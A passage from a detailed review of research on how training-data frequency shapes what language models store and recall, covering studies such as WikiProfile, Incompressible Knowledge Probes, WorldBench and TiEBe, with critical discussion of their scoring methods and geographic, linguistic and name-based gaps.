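The researchers also counted how often each name appeared in the training text, and how often each entity appeared under any of its names. When questions used the standard name, accuracy was related to the entity's total count even after controlling for the count of that name, but the name's own count added almost no further information about accuracy. When questions used an alternative name, both counts were usually related to accuracy. Text that uses one name for an entity seems to help a model answer questions that use another, but only partly. These relationships were weak, with correlations of 0.2 or less after controlling for the other count.

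Spelling variants can distort comparisons between groups. Two people may be mentioned equally often, but if one person's name has several common spellings in the Latin alphabet, a search for only one spelling will undercount that person's mentions. A question that uses a rare spelling may also get a wrong answer even though the model has stored the fact.

Name counts can also fail to predict behaviour when a model does not need to answer from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) gave OLMo-3-7B-Think 100 documents with questions about them, then replaced the names with fictitious ones. The fall in accuracy had no clear relationship with the average frequency of the document's original names in the training corpus, although documents with familiar names might have been expected to show the largest fall, because the model could no longer draw on what it knew. This average is a crude measure, however,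 and does not show how often the facts in question appeared in the corpus.

### The same fact from either end

A fact about two entities can also be easier to verify in one direction than in the other. A study by He and colleagues tested this with relations that hold whichever name comes first, such as marriage. They chose pairs in which one entity appeared in the corpus at least 100,000 times and the other no more than 1,000 times, and asked models whether the relation held.

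OLMo2-32B correctly answered yes for 71% of couples when the question named the famous spouse first, and for 45% when it named the obscure spouse first. For siblings, the figures were 79% and 68%. The gap was smaller when the rarer entity had more mentions, and disappeared when both had at least 100,000. For places that border each other, the order made no significant difference when the rarer place had under 1,000 mentions, and a difference of only two to three percentage points when it had between 1,000 and 100,000.

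He and colleagues suggest that text usually puts the better-known entity first. An article about Diego Maradona may mention his brother Raúl, but few texts start with Raúl. A model learning to predict the next word is therefore trained more often to go from Diego to Raúl than from Raúl to Diego.

However, every pair in the test was genuine, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. If a model agreed more readily when a question opened with a famous name, it would show the same gap without any difference in knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes for 89% of the rarest pairs of twin towns, compared with 18% for the much larger OLMo2-32B, and the smaller model probably didn't know so many more of them. Adding false pairs, such as a footballer and someone else's brother, would distinguish knowledge from a tendency to say yes.

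If the effect is real, the wording of an audit's questions could change its result. A model might fail to answer "Which company owns this Malawian brewery?" but still name the brewery when asked "Which breweries does this multinational own?", even though both answers may draw on the same sentence in the training text.

### Frequency and the network's internal structure

Frequency also seems to affect how a network organises facts. For some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, a single calculation can turn the network's internal numbers for any country into its numbers for the capital. Researchers call such a relation *linear* because the calculation multiplies the country's numbers by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Merullo and colleagues fitted one calculation for each of about two dozen relations, using eight examples per relation. They tested each calculation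 by altering the network's numbers for an entity, for example by changing those for Miles Davis and checking whether the network then predicted that he played the guitar instead of the trumpet.

The test worked best for relations whose entities often appeared together in the training text. Its success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of these co-occurrences, at 0.66 with mentions of the first entity, and at 0.59 with mentions of the second. In a model with 7 billion parameters, relations became almost perfectly linear above an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000. The study included only three models, so the effect of model size is uncertain.

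These thresholds were the same whether a model had trained on 41 billion tokens or 2 trillion. This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that a fact's share of the text matters more than the number of times it appears, but the number may be what limits learning once a fact is common enough for the model to have room for it. In 2 trillion tokens, 1,000 co-occurrences is one per 2 billion, while the earlier extrapolation for a model of 7 billion parameters put the threshold at one per 10 to 20 billion. Even if only a third of the co-occurrences state the fact, it would appear about once per 6 billion tokens, which is still more often than that threshold requires.

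A model can answer correctly without this structure. After being given five examples, the 7-billion-parameter model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear test succeeded for just 44% of the stars. The thresholds therefore apply to one way a network can organise common facts, and a model may still know a fact that falls below them.

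Merullo and colleagues also tried to use a model's internal structure to estimate how often various names appeared in its training text. They trained a statistical model on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when the statistical model used only GPT-J's accuracy and confidence. A method like this could help researchers study models whose weights are public but whose training text is secret.

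Individual estimates can be far off. GPT-J's corpus mentioned Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 mentions from Prince William's entry and 131 from Prince Harry's. The researchers also tried to estimate how often two entities appeared together, which is the count that best predicts whether a model knows a fact. Those estimates were barely better than always guessing the average.

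## Tests of frontier models: facts that are stored but not recalled

A frontier model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by giving models different amounts of help. They tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

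### Two kinds of test for each fact

One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, the passage ended with a question asking for the bassist's name.

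To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four ordinary questions. They asked twice for the bassist, in different words, and twice which band Paterson had formed. The remaining four of the ten questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either test that included the passage. It counted as recalled only if the model passed all four ordinary questions. The researchers always tested encoding with thinking switched off, because a model that thinks first might work out an answer it had not stored.

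By these rules, the strongest models, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking.

Smaller models more often lacked a fact altogether. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. This fits the theory that larger models have room for rarer facts. But the larger Gemma models also had more facts that they had encoded but could not recall, up to 40% of the total when they answered without thinking.

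### Rare and popular facts on Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro. The last row is the sum of the row above and the reported gains from thinking.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
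| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both encoded and recalled without thinking, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, this 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points. The other strong models showed the same pattern. Large recent models still know popular facts better, but for facts like these, little of the difference seems to come from storage.

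However, the scoring rules exaggerate this contrast. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding tests 99% of the time, but all four recall tests only 66% of the time. The same rules narrow a gap in encoding and widen a gap in recall. Pass rates of 93% and 77% on each encoding test would become 99.5% and 95%, while pass rates of 96% and 89% on each recall question would become 85% and 63%. These invented rates nearly reproduce the table, even though the gap on a single test is larger for encoding.

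In practice, a model that gets one question about a fact right will usually get the others right too, so the results are not independent and the distortion is smaller than in this example. Working out how much smaller would require pass rates for single questions.

The encoding test is also an easier test of recall, because a passage of about 100 words helps the model recall related facts and narrows the possible answers. The researchers chose answers they judged hard to guess, but testing a model on facts from after its training would show how often it can guess the answer from the passage alone. A model that fails with the passage may still have stored the fact in a form that this passage does not bring out.

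GPT-5 also recalled more encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and only struggle to produce it in reverse. However, a weaker link could give the same result, because a model can pick "Love and Money" from four bands if the name seems to fit Paterson better than the other three do.

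### Why thinking helps

It is not obvious why intermediate text should help with these questions, since they need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is right by chance. It might also let a model infer the answer from other facts, or help it recall a fact it had already stored.

Greater variety cannot be the main reason, because models gave the right answer more consistently with thinking switched on. The evidence against inference is less direct. Among facts that models could not recall without thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of those they had stored and at most 20% of the others. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking mostly helps models reach stored facts. They acknowledge that inference could explain some of this difference, since a model that has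 not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking helps models recall facts, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They tested the models on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, SimpleQA Verified and a sample of EntityQuestions. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit more from thinking than simple ones, although there were few such questions.

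In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking was replaced with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, before the model answered. The table shows how often a single answer was right. The last row comes from a later comparison in the same paper.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
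| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text thus produced more than three-quarters of the improvement. This may be because the model performs extra calculations as it processes each additional token, or because developers have trained these models to answer better in thinking mode, whatever the text contains. To test the second explanation, the researchers inserted "Let me think." only once. The model did worse than with the long filler, so length itself matters. More filler helped only up to a limit, about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA Verified.

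The content of the thinking also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong king with thinking switched off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers extracted related facts like these from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. It then answered the Nepal question correctly. Across both question sets, related facts helped more than filler of similar length.

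Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to these recalled facts. They base this on how often at least one of many attempts was right, which suits their interest in what a model could produce at best. The table suggests that the filler effect is larger for someone who asks once.

Recalling false facts while thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same question.

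This mechanism should help least with the most obscure entities. A model that knows nine kings of Nepal can use them to recall the tenth, but it may know nothing about a village mayor's predecessors. Models also don't always think in the most helpful way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that four models trained to think did not do their best thinking on factual questions by default, and that further training could improve it.

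### Obscure researchers and founding years

WikiProfile covers facts that Wikipedia states in the opening of an article. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which accuracy rises regularly with model size, covers more obscure facts. Bojie Li, who wrote the paper, first had GPT-5 write questions at every level of difficulty. About 82% of them fell into the two easiest of the seven levels, whatever difficulty Li had asked for, presumably because a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know. Li therefore drew most of the harder questions from Wikidata and databases of computer scientists.

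The questions about computer scientists ask for a person's area of research and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Naming only the area earns half a point, because a model could guess it. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations. The table shows average scores across 140 models of many sizes.

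| Citations | Researchers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Citations and a related measure of academic standing explained only about 35% of the variation between individuals. Some less cited researchers did well because they had created widely used software, whose documentation and tutorials repeat their names. Researchers with common East Asian surnames scored 23%, compared with 45% for people with unusual names and similar citation counts. A shared name makes it harder for a model to connect scattered mentions to one person. It also makes the data less reliable; Li found that some citation counts belonged to namesakes in other fields.

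For the Wikidata questions, Li grouped entities by how many Wikipedia language editions cover them and compared questions asking for a name with those asking for a founding or opening year.

| Language editions | Name correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Models knew the names of the most prominent entities best, but were no better at giving the years for these entities (47% correct) than for moderately prominent ones (53%). The drop may be chance, since the top group contains only 39 questions. But the pattern would be expected if text about a famous bridge repeats its name thousands of times and rarely includes the year it opened.

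The type of entity mattered too. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 percentage points better than expected from the number of language editions, and those of towns and other places about 31 points worse. Li's explanation is that reference lists constantly repeat details of journals, while a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia article. This is plausible, but Li did not count how often any training corpus states these dates.

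Errors in the source data can make a fact look more obscure than it is. For example, Wikidata gave the wrong founding year for one medical college. When Li corrected such errors, the affected questions moved from level 7, the most obscure, to level 5, because models had been answering them correctly all along.

An early version of the study reported that every model scored close to zero on the hardest questions (level 7), because it subtracted points for wrong answers. A critique by Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, pointed out that the results depended heavily on this penalty and found that the code did not match the description of the scoring. Li then dropped the penalty, which raised the scores at that level.

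Refusals count as failures, so Claude Sonnet 4 probably knows more than its score suggests. It scored 51% overall, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions at level 5, while the earlier model declined 15%.

### Why the two tests give different pictures

The best models have stored almost all the facts tested in WikiProfile, but they fail on most of the hardest questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Much of the difference comes from the choice of facts. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and developers usually include Wikipedia in their training text. Few computer scientists with 20 citations have a Wikipedia article. Calderon and colleagues warn that their WikiProfile results may not apply beyond Wikipedia.

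Having an article is not enough, though. Many of the towns, museums and bridges in Li's test also have an article, but the founding year may appear far down the page and nowhere else. Websites copy and paraphrase the opening of an article much more often than the rest, so WikiProfile probably draws on the best documented part of even an obscure page.

The hardest level in Li's test is also hard by design, since it consists of questions that all six reference models got wrong. Low scores on it are therefore weak evidence of how many of the world's facts the best models lack.

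Li's test also does not separate encoding from recall, so models may have stored some of the facts they failed to give. Comparing scores with and without thinking gives a rough check, because thinking in WikiProfile mostly helped models recall facts they had already encoded. Across 30 such comparisons, Li found that thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The gains were largest at levels 3 and 4 and disappeared at level 7, which suggests that models have not stored most level 7 facts. At level 6, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score nearly tripled with thinking, so it must have stored many facts that it could not otherwise recall. The check is imperfect because thinking made some models decline more questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points.

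The results most likely mean that recall is the main obstacle for well-documented facts in the largest models, while storage is still the main obstacle for facts that few documents state. Neither test shows whether the problem with the Nigerian health statistics is storage or recall. The statistics may be missing from the training text, and WikiProfile left out facts that change over time, such as a fertility rate.

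### Asking for everything a model knows

Giordano and Razniewski used an open-ended test in which the model chose which facts to state about an entity. They compared its statements with facts from the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. They measured *coverage*, the share of these reference facts that the model mentioned, and *precision*, the share of its statements that the documents supported. In tests of 20 models in September and October 2026, no model covered more than 35% of the reference facts.

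In a separate experiment in June 2026, with somewhat different scoring, they divided entities into three groups of 200 by the number of Wikidata statements about each.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
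| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

Only DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular entities by both measures. GPT-5.4 covered more about them, but a larger share of its statements about them was unsupported. Popularity made little difference to Llama 4 Scout's results.

These mixed results are weak evidence against a link between exposure and knowledge. The number of Wikidata statements is a poor proxy for exposure, as He and colleagues found. The prompt also suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which alone could raise coverage of popular entities. However, documents about famous entities usually contain more facts to cover, which could lower their coverage. Precision also depends on which passages are retrieved, because a true statement counts as unsupported if they don't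 mention it.

Willingness to answer affects these scores as much as it affects Li's. In a test of ten kinds of subject, GPT-5.4 did worst on people, and returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people. More thinking can make a model answer more without making it more reliable. When it thought more, Claude Opus 4.6 left 15 of 500 entities blank, down from 90, and its coverage rose from 17% to 31%, but its precision fell from 71% to 54%. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little.

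The researchers also asked about 100 entities that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A model can therefore answer a question about an obscure entity without having stored anything about it.

### Facts with conflicting accounts

When documents disagree, a model may store one version and lose the other. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called ElephantBench. They started from web pages that a common quality filter would discard and searched for pairs that contradicted each other. For example, one page dates Mother Teresa's birth to 26 August 1910 and another to 27 August. The benchmark has 1,094 questions, and a complete answer must give every accepted version and nothing false.

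| Model | All versions | Some versions | None, or a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 50% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 2% | 17% | 81% |

The best models almost always knew at least one version. This does not show that they know rarely mentioned facts, because the researchers kept a question only if authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, independently supported both versions. That rule excluded facts that appear in only one or two obscure places. Mother Teresa is well known, even if some of the pages about her are obscure.

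An incomplete answer can also be acceptable. One of two conflicting dates must be wrong, but the test gives a model the same mark whether it reports only the right date or only the wrong one. The test measures whether a model can report a disagreement, which is more useful to a historian than to someone who wants the best-supported date.

Pan, Lu and colleagues counted the documents supporting each version of a fact and estimated the effect of each count while holding the other constant. With more documents for the more common version, models failed less often but gave more incomplete answers. They gave more complete answers when the less common version had more documents, and an increase of one standard deviation in that count was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete answers. The counts come from a public collection of discarded pages rather than any model's training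 text, so this is only a correlation. It suggests that exposure affects which version of a fact a model gives, as well as whether it can answer.

Averaged over all 32 models, 39% of answers about people, organisations and events were complete, compared with 12% for government and civic affairs and 6% for consumer products and services. The researchers suggest that models do better on the first group because developers use Wikipedia repeatedly, while models are exposed less to vote counts and product prices.

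Thinking usually helped, and added 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some cases, however, a model gave both versions without thinking but only one with thinking, because its reasoning had labelled that one the consensus.

### What an overall score hides

Claude Fable 5.1's 68% on AA-Omniscience is an average over all the questions in that test, and a model's average can be much higher than its score on obscure questions. On Li's test, which has seven levels, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% overall and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, but even the best models answer only about a quarter of the questions at level 7. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 15 percentage points overall, but by 47 points at level 6 (67% to 20%). Part of that larger gap is probably due to Claude declining to answer more often. Even so, the level 6 scores are a better guide than the overall scores for someone who needs an answer about an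 obscure subject.

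## Audits by country, person and company

A model's average score also hides which places, people and firms it knows least about. To find these gaps, researchers ask the same models about many of each and compare the error rates. Most of the audited models are now old, but Afolabi and colleagues' 2026 test on Nigeria showed that the gaps persist in newer ones.

### Statistics for every country

The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country, so researchers can ask models the same question about each country. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models from 2023 on 11 of these statistics, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Each model received 2,225 questions covering about 200 countries.

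The error on each question is

|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the World Bank's figure, averaged over three years. If the true value is 10, an answer of 20 has an error of 0.5, and so does an answer of 5. An answer ten times too large has an error of 0.9. Since the error cannot exceed 1, a few wild answers cannot dominate a country's average.

The mean error was 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and 13 were European. The 15 with the highest errors were all low-income, and their errors were nearly three times as large. Every model's error varied by at least 0.1 across regions.

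Part of the income gap may come from the error formula. Suppose one country emits 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and another emits 8, and a model's answer is 0.2 tonnes too high for both. The formula gives an error of 0.5 for the first country and 0.02 for the second. Poor countries tend to have low emissions, and emissions were among the statistics with the largest gaps. Some statistics are also easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone in them has electricity, so a model can answer 100% without knowing anything about the country.

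Moayeri and colleagues also left out the 11% of questions for which they could not extract a number, usually because the model had not given one. If a model did not answer a question about Chad, the measured error for Chad therefore did not rise.

The researchers suspect that the amount of training text plays a large role, but they did not measure it. They note that the World Bank's data complicate this explanation, because the data cover all countries and are probably in the training text of many models. Some answers even cited the Bank, but these were no more accurate than the rest. The explanation still works if models learn such figures mainly from other text, because news articles and reports probably repeat France's figures much more often than Malawi's.

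Hung's audit of Llama-3 8B has a similar design, with eight questions about each country on subjects such as AI patents, private investment and computing power. Only 11% of the replies contained a number. Another 44% contained a statement that the model had no data, and most of the rest were general discussions of the country.

Ten of the 30 countries with the most refusals were in Sub-Saharan Africa, but about seven would be expected by chance because the region has nearly a quarter of all countries. The 20 countries for which the model most often gave a number include Laos and Madagascar, but not the United States, China or the United Kingdom. Angola is on both lists. With only eight questions per country, one or two replies can change a country's place. The audit is therefore very weak evidence that the model knows less about poor countries.

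### Events and news

Questions about events depend less on the quality of a country's statistics. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) collected the sources, mostly news articles, cited on Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events in a given year. They then had a language model write questions from these sources. The dataset has 23,446 questions on events from 2015 to April 2025, covering 22 countries and a "World" category. About a quarter are translations into local languages.

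The researchers tested nine models. Twelve countries scored at least 20 percentage points below the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points, for the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some models had no training text from the last few years, but leaving out events from 2023 onwards changed little. Nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40.

The table shows how closely countries' average scores on the earlier events followed four national indicators, as rank correlations.

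| Indicator | Questions in English | Questions in local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Human Development Index | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average years of schooling | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Population | 0.15 | 0.02 |

These figures are imprecise because they cover only 22 countries. A correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the first column cannot show that GDP matters more than schooling. The correlations are higher in local languages probably largely because accuracy dropped sharply in Amharic and Tok Pisin, the languages used for Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, which have two of the three smallest economies in the test.

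These questions differ from country to country, unlike the World Bank ones. The Wikipedia pages list 3,843 events for the United States and 65 for Papua New Guinea. A short list probably contains only a country's most important events, while a long one also includes minor ones. If so, the test understates the gap between countries in how well models know equally important events.

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, asked three models to judge whether statements from news articles were true. They used 100 statements from each of six regions. Half were false, and all were published before the models' training ended. The table shows the percentage that each model judged correctly from memory.

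| Region | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 97% | 96% |
| Europe | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Asia-Pacific | 73% | 87% | 84% |
| Middle East | 63% | 85% | 76% |
| Latin America | 60% | 82% | 83% |
| Africa | 43% | 66% | 67% |

The models could also answer "unclear", which counted as wrong. GPT-4o did so for 184 of the 600 statements, so its low scores partly reflect caution. When given the article behind each statement, every model scored at least 97% in every region. The models therefore lacked the information to judge the African statements, which were not confusing in themselves.

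Letting the models look things up on Wikipedia lowered their accuracy. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 65% to 33% and Claude's from 85% to 49%, mainly because they answered "unclear" more often. Llama 3.3's fell by only two points. The accuracy gap between the first three regions in the table and the last three grew from 14 to 29 points for Claude and from 14 to 16 for Llama 3.3, and stayed at 19 for GPT-4o. Coelho and colleagues suggest that a general encyclopedia is a poor source for local news claims, which would explain why accuracy fell most where it was already lowest. GPT-4o's unchanged gap does not fit that explanation well.

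### The language of the question

Most audits use English questions, which may miss facts that a model can recall only in another language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models correctly answered Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from, but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

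The researchers then put about 800 questions of this kind to 14 models in 13 languages. The questions concerned people, cities, landmarks and festivals from 13 countries, each associated with one of the languages. Every model made fewer errors when the language matched the country. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in the matching language and 9.9% of the time in the others. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 10% and 46%.

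A possible explanation is that the training text mostly mentions Al Shashai in Arabic. The model would then link his Arabic name strongly to Saudi Arabia but the English spelling only weakly, so it would have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it in English. Similarly, models can recall a fact when given one of an entity's names but not when given another.

However, guessing could produce the same result. When a question is asked in the language of the country it concerns, that country is always the answer. A model that replied "Nepal" to every question in Nepali would get all the questions about Nepal right and all the others wrong. Ruling this out would require checking how often models wrongly name the country associated with the language. Some errors also come from misreading a name. Asked in English, Llama-3-70B placed Dijon in France, but in Hindi it misread the name as part of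 "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) present XNationQA, a test covering 1,760 wars, leaders, monuments and national parks from nine countries. They wrote multiple-choice questions about dates and locations and translated them into seven languages. All the options in a location question are in the same country, so a model can't locate an Indian park just by guessing from the Hindi that the answer is in India.

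In this test, models often did better in English than in the country's own language. Averaged over all nine countries, GPT-4 correctly located 97% of national parks in English, 75% in Japanese and 60% in Chinese. The missing cue may explain why this result differs from Aggarwal and colleagues', but the two tests also used different entities. Tanwar and colleagues took theirs from lists in English Wikipedia, so every entity appears in some English text. Models could still recall someone more easily in Arabic if only the Arabic press had covered them.

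The researchers also took the facts that a model knew in at least one language and measured what share of them it knew in all seven. For GPT-4, this share was 63% for monuments and 28% for leaders' birth years. For Mixtral, an open model, the share for monuments was 2%, but it rose to 72% when the comparison covered only English, German, Spanish and Russian.

These figures exaggerate how much knowledge is tied to a language, because lucky guesses count as knowledge. GPT-4 answered one four-option question per entity in each language. Pure guessing would give at least one right answer in seven tries 87% of the time, and seven right answers almost never. Many facts that GPT-4 did not know in any language would therefore be counted as known in one language but not in another. Some low scores also have little to do with knowledge. One Llama 2 model scored 4% on monuments in Hindi, far below the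 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Although the models did better in Western languages, they did not consistently know more about Western countries. GPT-4 scored nearly 80% on questions about the United States, China and India, and models sometimes knew more about India, China or Japan than about Germany or Spain. The OLMo 2 corpus mentions China twice as often as Germany, which fits these results for at least those two countries. However, the questions differ by country, and none concern Africa or South America.

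An audit in English can therefore underestimate what a model has stored about countries that people mostly write about in other languages. But this probably explains little of the gap for notable events. In TiEBe, switching to the local language changed average accuracy by less than 3 points for 10 of 16 countries, and the largest changes were drops. The models in the Nigerian test also did badly in every language. The language of the audit may matter more for people and events that only local sources describe, but tests rarely include them.

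### Scholars, medallists and gender

Audits of people often use academics, because databases record their publications and citations. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 scholars across ten disciplines and eight world regions. They chose about half of the scholars from the most cited quarter and the rest from the least cited quarter. They scored the models on the share of each scholar's recorded coauthors whose surnames they gave.

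Against Google Scholar's lists, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.21 for highly cited scholars and 0.09 for less cited ones. Mixtral scored 0.15 and 0.08, and Llama 4 Scout 0.12 and 0.06. These scores include loose surname matches, some of which are accidental. With the strictest matching rule, DeepSeek R1's scores fell to 0.11 and 0.03, a larger relative difference between the two groups.

The true gap may be wider, because the researchers discarded replies that contained no answer or a list that the databases did not support. Judging by the published averages, about 70% of the replies they kept for Llama 4 Scout concerned highly cited scholars, so the model seems to have failed more often on less-cited ones.

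The advantage of highly cited scholars was not statistically significant for DeepSeek R1 in Sub-Saharan Africa and in clinical medicine, or for Mixtral in North Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi take this as a sign that the training text represents less cited scholars in these groups relatively well.

The evidence for that reading is weak. When the researchers used OpenAlex, a larger database, for comparison, the advantage was significant for both models in every region and discipline. Each region also contributes only about 200 scholars, so a real difference can easily go undetected. And a small gap can mean that a model has learned little about highly cited African scholars, rather than a lot about less cited ones.

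Citations are a rough measure of how much text names a person. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) extended the questions about researchers in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to 4,685 people, tools and other named things. They gave 36 models a name and a short description, such as a job and employer, and asked what else the model knew. A reply counted as recognition only if it included a correct, specific fact that no one could guess from the description. Models almost never passed this test for invented people.

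| Group | Average share of models that recognised each member |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 92% |
| Open-source software projects | 87% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 10% |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 9% |

Citation counts and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation between researchers. Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people whose names are attached to a named work, such as a method or an award-winning paper. An Olympiad medal is rare, but the medallist's name may appear in little more than a list of results. This explanation is consistent with the effects of exposure, but they did not count mentions in any training corpus.

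Few studies test recall by gender. Li and Shi found a gender gap of 0.085 among computer science faculty, on a scale where 1 means that every model recognises a person. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models did worse on people with common East Asian surnames, so some of the gender gap may be due to names if the share of women varies between name origins.

Kalhor and Mashhadi report that their earlier study of coauthor lists found no gender bias in the names that models produced, but did find higher accuracy for researchers with Asian and White names. That seems to conflict with the result for East Asian surnames, though the tasks are different. A common surname makes a person harder to identify, but it may make a match on a list of coauthors more likely. Neither study compared men and women with equal numbers of mentions, so a gap could reflect how much has been written about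 each group.

### Company revenues

Companies listed on US stock exchanges allow a cleaner comparison than countries, because they report to the same regulator, mostly in the same language and format. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 questions about the annual revenues of 17,621 listed companies between 1980 and 2022. They counted answers within 10% of the reported figure as right and other figures as wrong, and put replies without a number in a third category.

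Models did better on companies with a higher market value, the total price of a company's shares. The table shows how a tenfold increase in market value changed the odds of a right answer and of a wrong number. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

| Model | Odds of a right answer | Odds of a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
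| Llama-3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

For example, if Llama-3 70B gave the right revenue for 20% of companies worth $100 million, it would be expected to do so for about 40% of those worth $1 billion.

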